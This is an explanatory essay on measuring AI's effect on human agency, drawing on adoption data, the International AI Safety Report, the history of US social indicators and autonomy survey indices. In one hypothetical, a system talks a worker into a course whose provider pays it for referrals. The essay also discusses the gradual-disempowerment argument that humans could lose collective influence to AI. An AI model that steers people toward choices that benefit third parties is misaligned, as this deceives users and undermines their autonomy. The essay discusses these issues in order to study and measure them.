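# Building population-level indicators of AI's effect on human agency

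## What the indicators would have to show

A population-level indicator of AI's effect on human agency would be a statistic, published at regular intervals, that people could use to judge whether AI systems are increasing or reducing their ability to set their own goals, do things for themselves and take part in shared decisions. Governments publish comparable figures for other conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as poverty. No accepted national measure of AI's effect on agency seems to exist yet, though there are counts of AI users, surveys of how people feel about AI, experiments on individual users and several proposals.

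Adoption figures alone cannot distinguish a population that can do and decide more with AI than it could before from one that cannot manage without it. Consider two imaginary countries where 65% of adults use an AI system every week. In the first, a shopkeeper with a new lease asks the system about the clauses she doesn't understand, disputes some of its answers, and gets better terms from the landlord than she could have won alone. If the service went down for a month, she would be slower, but she would cope. In the second, a shopkeeper forwards the lease to the system, signs whatever comes back, and could not say what she has agreed to. When the service fails there, offices close because the people who knew how to do the work by hand have left and nobody replaced them.

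Real adoption figures have this limit too. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 60.9% in Singapore were using generative AI in the second half of 2025. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives 70.1% for the Emirates, 31.3% for the United States and 17.8% for the world. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so occasional and all-day users count the same. The estimates come from its own anonymised usage data, adjusted for device market share, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates, notes that countries with too little data are given a regional average. Better data would fix these problems but not the larger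 one, which is that both shopkeepers use AI and so both count as adopters.

### Agency and its parts

Human agency is people's ability to form goals they endorse and act on them effectively, alone or together. Autonomy is the part of agency that involves acting from one's own values rather than from pressure or manipulation. Skill is what a person can do through their own knowledge and practice. It shows in unassisted performance, which is how well they do a task with no AI available. Independence is the ability to keep functioning at an acceptable level if a given AI system becomes unavailable. Disempowerment is a loss of agency, whether in one person's situation or in people's collective influence.

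A person can have skill without independence from AI, or the reverse. A translator may keep all her skills but lose her independence because her clients now set deadlines that nobody could meet without AI. Someone who could never read a lease loses no skill by asking a chatbot about one, and stays independent as long as there is a free legal advice office nearby.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses these terms differently. Its widest term is autonomy, the effective ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. It divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and did not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means the opportunity, ability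 and freedom to enact one's choices. Competence (understanding, planning and self-regulation) supports both. The report's "autonomy" therefore covers roughly the individual side of human agency as defined above, and its "authenticity" is close to autonomy in that definition. An indicator that takes survey questions from one vocabulary and definitions from the other will measure the wrong thing.

The distinctions matter because AI can strengthen some parts of agency while weakening others. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions moved toward the ones the model suggested. Such a writer may finish sooner and agree with the finished essay, so a questionnaire about output or satisfaction would record only a gain. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' unassisted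 detection of tumours fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI, a loss that data on AI-assisted diagnoses alone would not reveal.

### Feeling capable and being capable

Perceived agency is how capable and in control people say they feel, as distinct from what they can do. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. They used video diaries, interviews of about two hours in homes and offices, and follow-up calls. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of personal agency, which held up surprisingly well when chatbots failed. A chatbot told one business owner it would make her an investor presentation, then failed to produce it ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself but kept using the chatbot because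 she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

Some participants tied the feeling to concrete results, such as higher pay or a repaired door. Others worried that they were getting slower at thinking for themselves. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be increased confidence without any new skill, and interviews of this kind can't show which.

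A split within the same people's answers is more useful for anyone designing an indicator. They felt more capable personally, but their sense that they could change systems or bring about collective change stayed flat or fell. Gains that Beacock and colleagues class as "structural" were rarer, and most of the examples involve getting through a system rather than having a say in how it runs. A father in Singapore, for instance, learned enough about autism to judge whether a clinician was worth the fee. A German actor in the study spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

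Google funded this small study. Its participants were recruited because they used AI heavily, and most of them used ChatGPT before AI agents were widespread. The study can't show how common the split is in any population, but it does give a reason to doubt a survey with a single question about feeling in control, since a rise and a fall could cancel out in the results.

### Why effects on individuals do not add up

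Suppose that somebody solved the problem of measuring one person's agency, and measured everyone. The national total would still mislead, for two separate reasons.

Gains and losses can fall on different people, so an average near zero may mean that nothing changed or that some people gained while others lost. Employment is not the same as agency, but the employment research that Bengio and colleagues review illustrates this. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that employment in American jobs exposed to AI had fallen for younger workers while it held steady or rose for older ones. They also found that after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelancers fell in writing and translation and rose by 24% in machine learning programming.

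The other reason is that collective agency, what people can bring about together through a vote, a union or a public hearing, is not a sum of individual abilities. Suppose a town planning office used to get 50 letters of objection to a large project. With AI it gets 5,000, each better argued than its sender could have managed alone. The officials can't read them all, so they buy a system to summarise them, and that system now makes some of the judgements about which objections matter. An indicator that added up what each letter writer gained would show a large improvement, even though the town's residents may have less say than before.

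Science provides a real example of the problem. The United Nations Development Programme's 2025 Human Development Report, *A Matter of Choice*, asks how much society gains when individual scientists produce better work with AI, given that their work as a whole might also become less varied. Testing scientists one at a time would not detect this loss, because variety depends on how their work differs. Tests of individuals can also miss group-level gains. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which AI systems helped people hold constructive discussions on divisive topics, but a participant might be no more skilled or independent afterwards.

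### Two expectations about where this leads

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could collectively lose influence without any AI system rebelling or a sudden jump in capability. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and household spending makes up most of GDP, so firms have to attend to what people want. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. The paper points to rentier states, which depend largely on oil and other outside income, as places where that reason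 is weaker.

If AI takes over the labour and the thought, people's implicit hold on these systems weakens. Much of their explicit hold weakens too, because a strike has little force when nobody needs the workers. Where a system already rewards something bad for people, AI may pursue that reward more effectively. These problems also spread between systems, since money can buy policies that bring in more money. Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. For example, a state that supports its citizens out of AI profits solves their income problem, but it also gains leverage over them because they no longer fund it. In the extreme case, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes at all, which the researchers count as an existential catastrophe.

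Relative disempowerment, the milder version described by Kulveit and colleagues, is harder to measure. People stay prosperous, perhaps more so than ever, while their share of influence shrinks. GDP and household income could rise throughout. It can also happen while each AI system follows its instructions, so testing systems one at a time would not detect it.

All of this is reasoning from mechanisms and historical analogy; nobody has measured a trend. Expert opinion adds a little. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks over several anonymous rounds in late 2025. The experts who rated power centralisation, meaning the concentration of power and resources in a few hands, gave it on average an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practice continues. This risk is related to the one Kulveit and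 colleagues describe, but theirs also includes power passing from people generally to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues are clear that the numbers summarise beliefs. The ranking also depended on the question, with overreliance on AI coming eighth when experts named their top concerns and twentieth when they rated severity.

*A matter of choice* (UNDP, 2025) states the opposite expectation most fully. UNDP defines human development by the choices people have and can realise, and holds that AI's effect on those choices depends less on what the technology can do than on who deploys it, for whom, and with what accountability. Its main example is radiology. By 2025 there was a global shortage of radiologists, despite a 2016 forecast that they would disappear within a decade. Reading images was only one of their tasks, and the software freed time for the others while creating new ones, such as interpreting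 its recommendations. UNDP also points to live captioning and sign-language translation, which let people with disabilities do things they could not do before, and to call centres, where AI helps new staff more than experienced staff.

UNDP does not expect this to happen by itself. It warns about AI that cuts jobs without raising productivity, and about how few people have any say over the technology. Its recommendations therefore focus on incentives: tax and labour policy that favours AI that complements workers, research directed toward socially useful ends, and education and health care that equip people to use AI well.

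The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can sustain such choices. Kulveit and colleagues think a firm or state that insists on close human oversight will fall behind competitors that don't, and they regard limits on AI's influence mainly as stopgaps. UNDP answers, in effect, that incentives and institutions decided how earlier technologies turned out. The radiologist case supports UNDP on a narrower point, that automating a task need not reduce demand for the people who did it. But that case involves software that does part of a job, and the disempowerment argument applies when AI can do nearly all of it.

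Early on, the two accounts make many of the same predictions, including more output, higher incomes, and people saying they get more done. They differ over whether people's decisions still influence what happens, and whether people could get by if they refused the AI or lost access to it. An indicator that covers only the shared predictions would not help show which account is right.

### From a concept to a published number

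A social indicator is a statistic, measured repeatedly over time, that stands for a social condition nobody can observe directly. Researchers call that condition the construct, which here is agency. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects its construct and not something else.

Bengio and colleagues note that many AI benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to assess, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question, which inflates its score. Agency measures could have a similar validity problem. Answers to a question about control may reflect confidence or good mood, and a count of completed tasks may reflect how good the software is.

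Getting from the construct to a number that a government publishes takes roughly these steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the end:

1. Define the construct, including whose agency is at issue and over what.
2. Collect evidence of several kinds, such as survey answers, tests of unassisted performance, records of conversations with AI, and records of who makes decisions.
3. Choose between a composite index, which scores, weights and combines several indicators into one number, and a dashboard, which sets them side by side.
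4. Estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same population without the AI systems in question.
5. Protect the measure against Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.
6. Find an institution that will keep publishing the result, and others that will act on it.

The field had not finished the first step as of February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues found no consensus definition of autonomy for people's interactions with AI. Outside researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems, and few studies run long enough to separate a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that individual losses build up into a loss for society highly speculative. They say researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects, which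 leaves open whether the effects exist.

Kulveit and colleagues lack an external reference point for many of the systems they care about. Someone can check a thermometer by putting it in boiling water, but there is no society with a known amount of human influence against which to check an indicator. They suggest candidate metrics, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but leave open how to tell helpful augmentation from displacement and at what level the loss of human influence would become critical.

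## The first social indicators and why the American programme ended

The term "social indicators" comes from an attempt to trace the side effects of a technology. In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to study how the space programme might affect American life, including its unintended effects. According to the Academy's *Space Exploration and Society*, the researchers looked for ways to anticipate, detect and measure such effects. They had too little data to detect much. The *Encyclopedia of Sociology* entry *Social Indicators* recounts that some of them then tried to design a system of statistics to detect any kind of social change. Harvard professor Raymond Bauer edited the resulting 1966 book, also called *Social Indicators*.

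One of his co-authors, Albert Biderman, checked whether the two main compendia of federal statistics had figures for 81 national goals that a presidential commission had drawn up in 1960. He found data for only 59% of the goals, according to *Social Indicators*, a review written for Congress (Knezo, 1973). Every goal for education, health and economic growth had figures, but only 3 of the 13 for the arts, science and technology did. Coverage was also poor for the democratic process and "the status of the individual", the two headings closest to agency.

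One problem was that agencies produced most social statistics as a by-product of running programmes. Wilbur Cohen, a senior official at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, complained that the government knew how many people received public assistance but very little about those who managed without it. Bauer wanted statistics that were closer to people's lives. He argued that health statisticians had moved from counting deaths to counting illness, and that the most relevant measure would be whether people could perform their roles as workers, students or parents, which is nearly a measure of agency.

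A second call for better social statistics also grew out of worries about technology. Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress in 1964, after a decade of persistent unemployment, when some people feared that machines would eventually eliminate all but a few jobs. Unemployment had fallen to about 4% by the time the commission published *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The commission still wanted a "system of social accounts", because gross national product (GNP) was a poor guide to whether people were better off. If a factory pollutes a stream and then builds a filtration plant, both the factory and the plant add to GNP. National averages also hid what was happening to particular places and groups.

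The accounts would cover the social costs and benefits of innovations, social ills such as crime, progress toward goals such as decent housing, and economic opportunity and social mobility. The commissioners conceded that "accounts" was perhaps the wrong word, because sociologists had established few consistent relationships, even between factors such as unemployment and delinquency. They recommended giving the job to the Council of Economic Advisers, the President's panel of economists.

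Both efforts started with a technology and ended by asking for better statistics on society as a whole. The Academy's study produced Bauer's volume, a historical comparison with the railways and an essay on method, but these fell well short of estimating what the space programme had changed. A data series on schooling or crime can show that a country is changing, but it cannot by itself show how much of the change the space programme caused.

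### Description first, or a report to the President

William Ogburn, a Chicago sociologist, had trained many of the people who took up Bauer's idea. He directed the research for *Recent Social Trends* (1933), which President Hoover had commissioned. The report had more than 1,500 pages on population, health, education and many other subjects. It offered little help with the Depression, partly because Ogburn thought a social report should present facts and trends without interpretation or policy advice.

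*Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* (Cobb and Rixford, 1998) traces that attitude to 1873, when Carroll Wright took over the Massachusetts labour statistics bureau. The governor had removed its first directors, who had used the figures to argue the workers' case. Wright presented himself as a neutral technician while arguing in public that the facts would prevent labour agitation. Cobb and Rixford call this pseudo-objectivity and think Ogburn passed it on to students such as Biderman and Eleanor Sheldon.

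The other model was economics. Economists had forecast the effects of the 1964 tax cut with apparent accuracy, and a White House council and an annual report had been devoted to their field since 1946. Bertram Gross, who also contributed to the 1966 volume, wanted an equivalent social report. In March 1966 President Johnson told the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to develop the necessary statistics. The economist Mancur Olson led the work, and the department released *Toward a Social Report* in January 1969, on the administration's last day. *Time*, in *Social Policy*, called it a "farewell gift" to President Nixon.

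The report's short chapters covered health, social mobility, the physical environment, income and poverty, public order, and learning, science and art. The last chapter covered participation and alienation, so the federal government's first attempt at a social report did include something close to agency. The report was a sketch, though, and Taeuber's (1970) critical review, also titled *Toward A Social Report*, discussed in detail its brevity and its preoccupation with measurement problems.

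Olson's definition of an indicator was stricter than most. He required a statistic of "direct normative interest", meaning that people were better off if it moved the right way while other things stayed equal. A measure of health could pass this test, but the number of doctors fails it, as would the number of people using AI.

Senator Walter Mondale tried to make social reporting permanent by law. His bills would have created a Council of Social Advisers, with three members appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and required the President to report every year on the nation's social condition, including alienation and political participation. The first bill, introduced in 1967, died in committee. (Mondale describes it as his own, while Knezo credits Senator Fred Harris with introducing it.) The Senate passed later versions in September 1970 and July 1972, but the House never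 acted, and both the Johnson and Nixon administrations opposed a new body.

In *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency* (1970), Mondale argued that the government was making social policy by hunch. Social scientists had understood conditions in Watts and Detroit before the riots, he wrote, but had published what they knew in scholarly journals. He quoted Joseph Califano, Johnson's domestic policy aide, who recalled that in 1965 the department running welfare couldn't say who was on it. It took almost two years to learn that only about 50,000 of the 7.3 million recipients were men who could possibly be called able-bodied.

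Mondale's other example was the Job Corps, a training scheme for poor young people. Government auditors put its cost at $6,000 to $8,000 a year per trainee and its success rate at 65%. The Nixon administration cut it back, and about 17,000 trainees lost their places. When members of Congress asked how other training schemes compared, the auditors marked the data "not available" in a footnote to their table. One scheme the administration had preferred later turned out to have a success rate of 30 to 50%.

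Sheldon thought all this was premature. She had been a programme officer at the Russell Sage Foundation and led the Social Science Research Council from 1972 to 1979, so funders took her opinion seriously. In her view, social goals were more ambiguous than economic ones, social problems were less well understood, and sociologists lacked theoretical foundations comparable to those of economists. She thought researchers should first collect good descriptive series, then work out categories that allowed them to generalise, and only later analyse social change. The Council under her leadership argued against even an annual social report.

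Both sides wanted more data, and each was partly right. The welfare figures support Mondale, because counting who was on the rolls required no theory of society, and the count contradicted a popular belief. The Job Corps case supports him less, because it lacked a comparison between programmes, which an annual report on social mobility would not have supplied. However, Sheldon's caution had no obvious stopping point. With Kenneth Land, a former colleague at the foundation, she held that an indicator fit for policy needed an agreed problem, a sound causal model, a set of social goals and some idea of the remedy. Cobb and Rixford describe academics of this school as wanting several decades of data and basic research before drawing conclusions, which is longer than most policy decisions can be delayed.

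### How the federal volumes became chartbooks

Nixon first attempted a social report of his own in July 1969, when he created a National Goals Research Staff in the White House to monitor social indicators and report every Fourth of July. It issued one report, in 1970, which stated that the staff had no role in setting goals. Mondale quotes a *New York Times* editorial that called the report a "disappointing evasion of responsibility". Knezo cites a political scientist who complained that it avoided race relations and urban decay and discussed the consumer movement without mentioning Ralph Nader. The White House then disbanded the staff.

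Responsibility for social indicators passed to the statisticians at the Office of Management and Budget and later to the Census Bureau. Between 1974 and the start of the 1980s the government published three large volumes, again called *Social Indicators*. Some people had hoped these would become the regular social report that Mondale wanted, but they contained hundreds of pages of charts and tables, arranged by subject, with little or no explanation of what the trends meant.

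Denis Johnston, who oversaw the second and third volumes, later wrote that the government had abandoned the original idea in favour of a more "factual" and "neutral" presentation that left readers to work out what the data meant and any implications for policy. Cobb and Rixford attribute the change to political pressure inside the Nixon administration and note that the Carter administration kept the format. Interpreting the data would have required the government to tell the public which conditions were getting worse under its own leadership. Ogburn's followers had already given a respectable scholarly reason for leaving interpretation out.

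### Testing the explanations

The third volume was the last. In the same period, the Social Science Research Council's centre for indicator research closed when its funding ran out, and several international agencies dropped related work. Cobb and Rixford collect seven explanations for the decline from retrospective essays. One essayist, Frank Andrews, had held a large federal grant for indicator research. Cobb and Rixford worked for an organisation that promoted its own alternative to gross domestic product. Nobody has tested the explanations formally, but comparing the work that ended with the work that continued gives some idea of how much weight each deserves.

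Budgets and ideology explain the timing best. Weak economies and large deficits gave governments a reason to cut, and the administrations that came to power around 1980 had less interest in social statistics. But Britain, which also had a conservative government from 1979, kept publishing its annual *Social Trends*, and West Germany started a regular social report in 1983. The American programme was in some trouble well before the cuts. Knezo reports that Murray Aborn of the National Science Foundation warned researchers at a conference in November 1971 that indicators might lose their special funding status without "significant progress". Recession and a change of government seem to have ended a programme that had already disappointed its backers.

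Cobb and Rixford put most weight on the lack of theory. An economist could say how a tax cut was supposed to affect jobs, but nobody had a comparable model of alienation, so a chart of it didn't show officials what to do. This is a persuasive explanation of why the volumes had so little influence, but a weaker one of why they ended. European governments kept publishing broad social reports without a general theory of society. Governments also went on publishing economic statistics after economic models failed to prevent the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Cobb and Rixford include that failure among the seven explanations too, because declining faith in economic modelling also hurt a movement that had taken economics as its example.

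The difficulty of agreeing whether a trend is good or bad seems to have done more damage, because it affected what the volumes contained as well as how they were received. Olson's kind of indicator works only if people agree on what needs improving and can tell what "better" would be. Biderman warned that even a rise in the FBI's crime index might result from changes that almost everyone would call improvements. Reported thefts, for instance, can go up because more households have insurance and need a police report to make a claim. Mondale's allies in the Senate saw the problem and amended his bill to add a commission on national goals. The federal volumes avoided it by reporting trends without judging them.

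The lack of a common unit seems the weakest of the explanations. Economists can add up unlike things in money, but health, safety and schooling have no such unit. This rules out a simple total and may have left the movement without a headline figure. The series can still be published separately, as they were in the federal volumes and continued to be in European reports.

Policymakers' lack of interest is harder to assess, because it may be a result of the other problems. A book of several hundred charts has no obvious user. But even a well-designed indicator may not change a decision. A critic quoted by Knezo pointed out that political resistance determined where Chicago put its public housing, and that better figures on the social costs would probably have made no difference. Policy can also change without good indicators. According to Cobb and Rixford, Congress passed the water pollution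 laws of the 1960s and 1970s largely on the strength of photographs of dead fish and the like, before anyone had good measurements of water quality. The *Encyclopedia of Sociology* suggests that the movement's supporters had too simple an idea of how knowledge affects policy, and so promised an influence that indicators rarely have.

### What survived

Much of the data collection outlived the movement. The clearest success is the national survey of crime victims. Police records miss crimes that nobody reports, so in the 1960s a presidential commission on crime had interviewers ask samples of the public whether they had been victims. These surveys generally found at least twice as much crime as the police had recorded, and they also showed the age, sex, race and income of the people affected. The surveys also have errors, because people forget or misdate events over a six-month recall period.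 Cobb and Rixford therefore advise against treating either source as the true figure. Comparing the two still lets researchers see where a police statistic may be misleading.

The American Housing Survey also continued, as did the General Social Survey, run by a research centre at the University of Chicago. Federal agencies kept issuing reports on single subjects, such as *Health, United States* and *The Condition of Education*. These reports are mostly descriptive, which counts against the idea that the broad volumes ended simply because they were descriptive. But each report had an agency that was responsible for its subject and would have needed many of the figures anyway, whereas the broad volumes covered many departments' subjects and no single department was responsible for them.

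Several European countries kept publishing comprehensive social reports, and Britain, the Netherlands and Germany were still doing so at regular intervals in the late 1990s. Cobb and Rixford cite two German researchers, Heinz-Herbert Noll and Wolfgang Zapf, who attribute this to explicit welfare-state policies, governments that were willing to intervene, innovative statistical agencies and "geographical centrality". The *Encyclopedia of Sociology* adds that the United States had no central statistical office to coordinate the work. A government with an explicit social policy has at least partly decided which trends count as improvements, and a central office can take responsibility for the report. With only a handful of countries to compare, it is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most.

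### What an agency indicator inherits

The American programme was weakest in the area that includes agency. Biderman found the gap in the 1960s, and Olson and Mondale both tried to fill it. Cobb and Rixford and the *Encyclopedia of Sociology* name surviving federal reports on health, education, science and crime, but none on participation or alienation. Sheldon and Land had expected something like this. In Knezo's summary, they argued that government agencies would produce objective figures tied to their own programmes and leave subjective or politically sensitive measures to outsiders. A statistic showing that citizens have less say over decisions would be politically sensitive and partly subjective.

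Deciding whether a change in an indicator is good or bad will be at least as hard as it was for crime. Suppose the share of people who write their own benefit appeals without AI falls from 60% to 30%. Perhaps people are losing the ability to argue their own case, or perhaps many who would never have appealed now do. If the publisher leaves readers to choose between these explanations, it has produced another chartbook. Choosing after seeing the figures will expose it to the same charge of partisanship that led to the first Massachusetts directors losing their jobs. It can instead state in advance what would make the fall a loss, such as fewer people being able to lodge an appeal if the AI service went down.

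Even if people agreed on which direction of change in each indicator was an improvement, there would be no common unit for comparing a deaf person's gain from live captioning with a doctor's loss of diagnostic skill. A change in either indicator would also not show that AI had caused it, which is the problem the NASA study began with.

Waiting for better foundations, as Sheldon advised, would do more harm for AI than for most of the subjects she covered. Once nearly everyone uses AI, nobody can go back and measure how the same people managed before, so a ten-year delay would lose the baseline for good. Starting without clear definitions can also waste the effort. The 1930 census sorted people into seven employment categories before officials had agreed what unemployment was, and some of the categories turned out to mix people with and without jobs. Judging by the crime survey, a workable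 compromise is to start a repeated survey on a narrow, well-defined question and leave the general theory for later.

An agency indicator would also need someone who could act on it. Cobb and Rixford describe how Santa Monica, in California, found that only 15% of its municipal vehicles ran on reduced-emission fuels and adopted a plan to reach 75% by 2000. The city could change the vehicles because it owned them. A school authority that learned its pupils could no longer write without AI could also act, because it controls much of how they are taught and examined. It is much less clear who would be responsible for a fall in a national figure for human agency.

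## Survey questions that measure agency

The American social reports were weak on agency. Poverty researchers later took up the problem because they wanted to know whether aid programmes gave poor people, especially women, more say over their lives. By 2008 they had proposed more than 30 definitions of empowerment and hundreds of indicators (Alkire, 2008, *Concepts and Measures of Agency*). Sabina Alkire directs the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a university research centre that has designed and tested many of the survey questions on agency.

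Much of this work starts from the economist Amartya Sen, who defined agency as what a person can do in line with their own idea of the good. Alkire's working definition is the ability to act on behalf of what one values and has reason to value. The condition "has reason to value" excludes aims such as cruelty.

Sen separates agency from capabilities, which are the worthwhile things a person is really free to do or be. A development programme can give villagers a clinic and better jobs without asking what they want, so they gain options they had no part in shaping. Exercising agency can also reduce a person's wellbeing. Alkire's example is someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter and ends up tired and anxious.

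Sen's definition is hard to turn into survey questions because what people value and what they have reason to value require different evidence. Alkire distinguishes autonomy from ability. Autonomy is whether people can act on their own values, which only they can report. Ability is whether they can do things researchers assume are worth doing, such as voting or taking a child to the emergency room, and an outsider can often check this. She wants surveys to cover both, since someone who is able to vote may do so only because a local militia expects it.

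Most studies did not measure agency directly and used stand-ins such as schooling or land. Alkire imagines two people with the same land and tools. One loves farming, while the other wants to play the guitar in the city and stays only because his parents are ageing. A measure based on assets would rate their agency as equal.

### Four kinds of question

In *Agency and Empowerment*, Ibrahim and Alkire (2007) proposed a shortlist of four internationally comparable indicators, using questions from earlier surveys where possible. The sample questions below are shortened from the Demographic and Health Surveys, from OPHI's *Missing Dimensions of Poverty Data* (2012), and from a survey of rural Bangladesh that Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Measuring Autonomy*.

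| Indicator | Sample question | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Control over personal decisions | On a ten-step ladder, how satisfied are you with your power to make decisions that change your life? | Which decisions the person had in mind |
| Autonomy in a particular domain | How far do you agree that you do your work because you'd get into trouble otherwise? Because it matters to you personally? | Whether the person achieves what they set out to do |
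| Household decision-making | Who usually decides on major purchases: you, your partner, both of you or someone else? | Whether the person wants to decide |
| Ability to change things in one's life and community | Can a woman like you generally change things in your community if she wants to? | What people could do by acting together |

General questions about agency hide differences between areas of life. One respondent may answer as an employee, and another as a citizen thinking about an upcoming election. A woman may have a great deal of power as a mother while custom keeps her out of paid work. Beacock and colleagues found a similar split between personal and collective agency among chatbot users.

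The household question doesn't distinguish a woman who leaves big purchases to her husband because they bore her from one whose husband won't let her decide. Alkire recommends following up, as other researchers had suggested, by asking whether the respondent could make the decision if they wanted to. OPHI's questionnaire includes a version of this follow-up.

That follow-up becomes more important once people hand decisions to software on purpose. Sen distinguishes control, which means making the choice oneself, from effective power, which means getting the outcome one would have chosen, because one would have chosen it. Someone who lets an AI system pick her electricity tariff gives up control, but she may keep effective power if the system follows her wishes and she can overrule it. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whose work Alkire draws on, uses the term "proxy agency" for getting others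 to act on one's behalf, and notes that people sometimes choose it to avoid the work of becoming competent themselves. A survey would therefore overstate the harm if it counted every delegated decision as a loss, but it would miss people who can no longer take a decision back if it ignored delegation.

The community question has a different limit. It asks about one person's influence, but as Bandura points out, a group of talented people may still work badly together.

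### How the Relative Autonomy Index works

The question about autonomy is the most developed of the four. Researchers usually score it with the Relative Autonomy Index, which comes from self-determination theory. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed this theory to explain how far people's actions are their own.

The theory sorts motives by how fully a person endorses the action. A woman who exercises, for example, has an external motive if her partner will be upset when she doesn't, and an introjected one if she worries that her friends will think poorly of her. Her motive is identified if she believes exercise is important for her health, integrated if she sees herself as a person who exercises, and intrinsic if she enjoys it. External and introjected motives count as controlled, and the rest as autonomous.

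The Bangladesh survey merged the autonomous motives into one question. For each domain, such as raising livestock or dealing with a serious health problem, respondents rated the external, introjected and autonomous motives from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true). They rated each one separately because people often have several reasons for the same action. The formula is:

Relative Autonomy Index = (−2 × external) + (−1 × introjected) + (3 × autonomous)

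When a survey measures identified and integrated motives separately, OPHI's *Technical Notes on Use of the Empowerment Module* recommends weights of −2, −1, +1 and +2. Scores range from −9 to 9 in either version. A positive score means that the person acts mainly from her own motives in that domain, and a negative score means that she acts mainly because of pressure.

The weights come from each motive's place in the theory. They add up to zero, so anyone who gives the same answer to every question scores 0. This is useful with respondents who agree to whatever the interviewer reads out, but a person with strong, conflicting motives also gets the same score as one with hardly any motive.

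*Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2015) illustrates the arithmetic with Miriam, a fictional factory worker. Her family pushed her to take the job, and she needs the wage, but she finds the work dangerous and boring. She rates the external motive 4, the introjected motive 3 and the autonomous motive 1. The index weights these ratings by −2, −1 and +3, so her score is −8 − 3 + 3, or −8.

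Suppose an AI system recommends that Miriam retrain as an electrician, and she does. Her answers about the new work would depend on how the recommendation reached her. The scores after the first row are invented.

| Miriam's situation | External | Introjected | Autonomous | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory job | 4 | 3 | 1 | −8 |
| She checks the advice against what she wants, then retrains | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
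| The job centre will stop her benefits if she ignores the system | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| The system talks her into a course whose provider pays for referrals | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The index score reflects the job centre's threat even though a computer produced the recommendation. But Miriam would get the same score whether she thought the advice through or the system steered her, because the question is whether her work reflects her values, and in both cases she sincerely believes that it does. This concern is not only theoretical, since people's opinions moved toward the ones a chatbot suggested in a writing experiment described by Bengio and colleagues. *Measuring Women's Agency* (2020), a review of measurement methods, treats setting goals, having a sense of control and acting on goals as separate dimensions. An AI survey would need at least one question about setting goals, such as whether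 the person had considered other options before taking the advice.

OPHI's existing answers also have no obvious place for AI. Respondents can agree that they work "because that is what other people tell me to do", and the options for a follow-up question about who would cause trouble for them are family, community, bosses and colleagues. A designer could add "because an AI system recommended it", but no published weight would fit, since taking good advice can be entirely autonomous. OPHI had a similar difficulty with people whose circumstances left them no choice, so it added a "no control" answer and kept it out of the index. A designer could sensibly treat the AI answer the same way.

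### What the tests in Bangladesh and Chad found

The Bangladesh data came from a survey of 5,500 households, representative of the rural population, conducted between December 2011 and March 2012. The survey covered 13 domains, using questions designed for an index of women's empowerment in agriculture. People answered questions about a domain only if they took part in decisions in it, so sample sizes varied widely. For example, 4,506 men and 5,168 women answered about minor household spending, but only 1,663 men and 1,525 women answered about protection from violence.

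In the four farming domains they tested most closely, Vaz and colleagues found the three kinds of motive that the theory predicts. Men's answers also followed the expected order, with external and introjected motives related to each other and neither closely related to autonomous ones. Women's answers did not follow this order, because in five domains connected with earning a living, women who reported strong external motives also tended to report autonomous ones. The researchers suggest that women may have internalized social norms, or that they work for the money and also value the work. They accept that this raises doubts about interpreting the index in the same way for men and women.

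The tests of consistency gave high scores, perhaps too high. On Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions move together and has a maximum of 1, the external question scored 0.99 among the 271 women who answered for all 13 domains. Each of those women must have given nearly the same answer for every domain. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy varies from one part of life to another, which is the main reason for asking about each domain separately. These women may have been unusual, since few women took part in all 13 kinds of decision, or they may have tired of the question.

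The best-known finding is that age, education and income are poor proxies for autonomy. The correlation between education and the index never exceeded 0.08, so schooling accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Age made no significant difference in any of the four domains for which Vaz and colleagues report detailed estimates. Income, measured by household spending per person, had a small effect for men, whose scores rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the 18-point range with each move up by one fifth of the distribution. For women, it had no significant effect in three of those domains, and in the fourth, protection from violence, their scores fell slightly as spending rose. Location mattered much more. People in Rangpur, one of the country's seven divisions, scored 1.3 to 3.3 points lower than comparable people in the baseline division.

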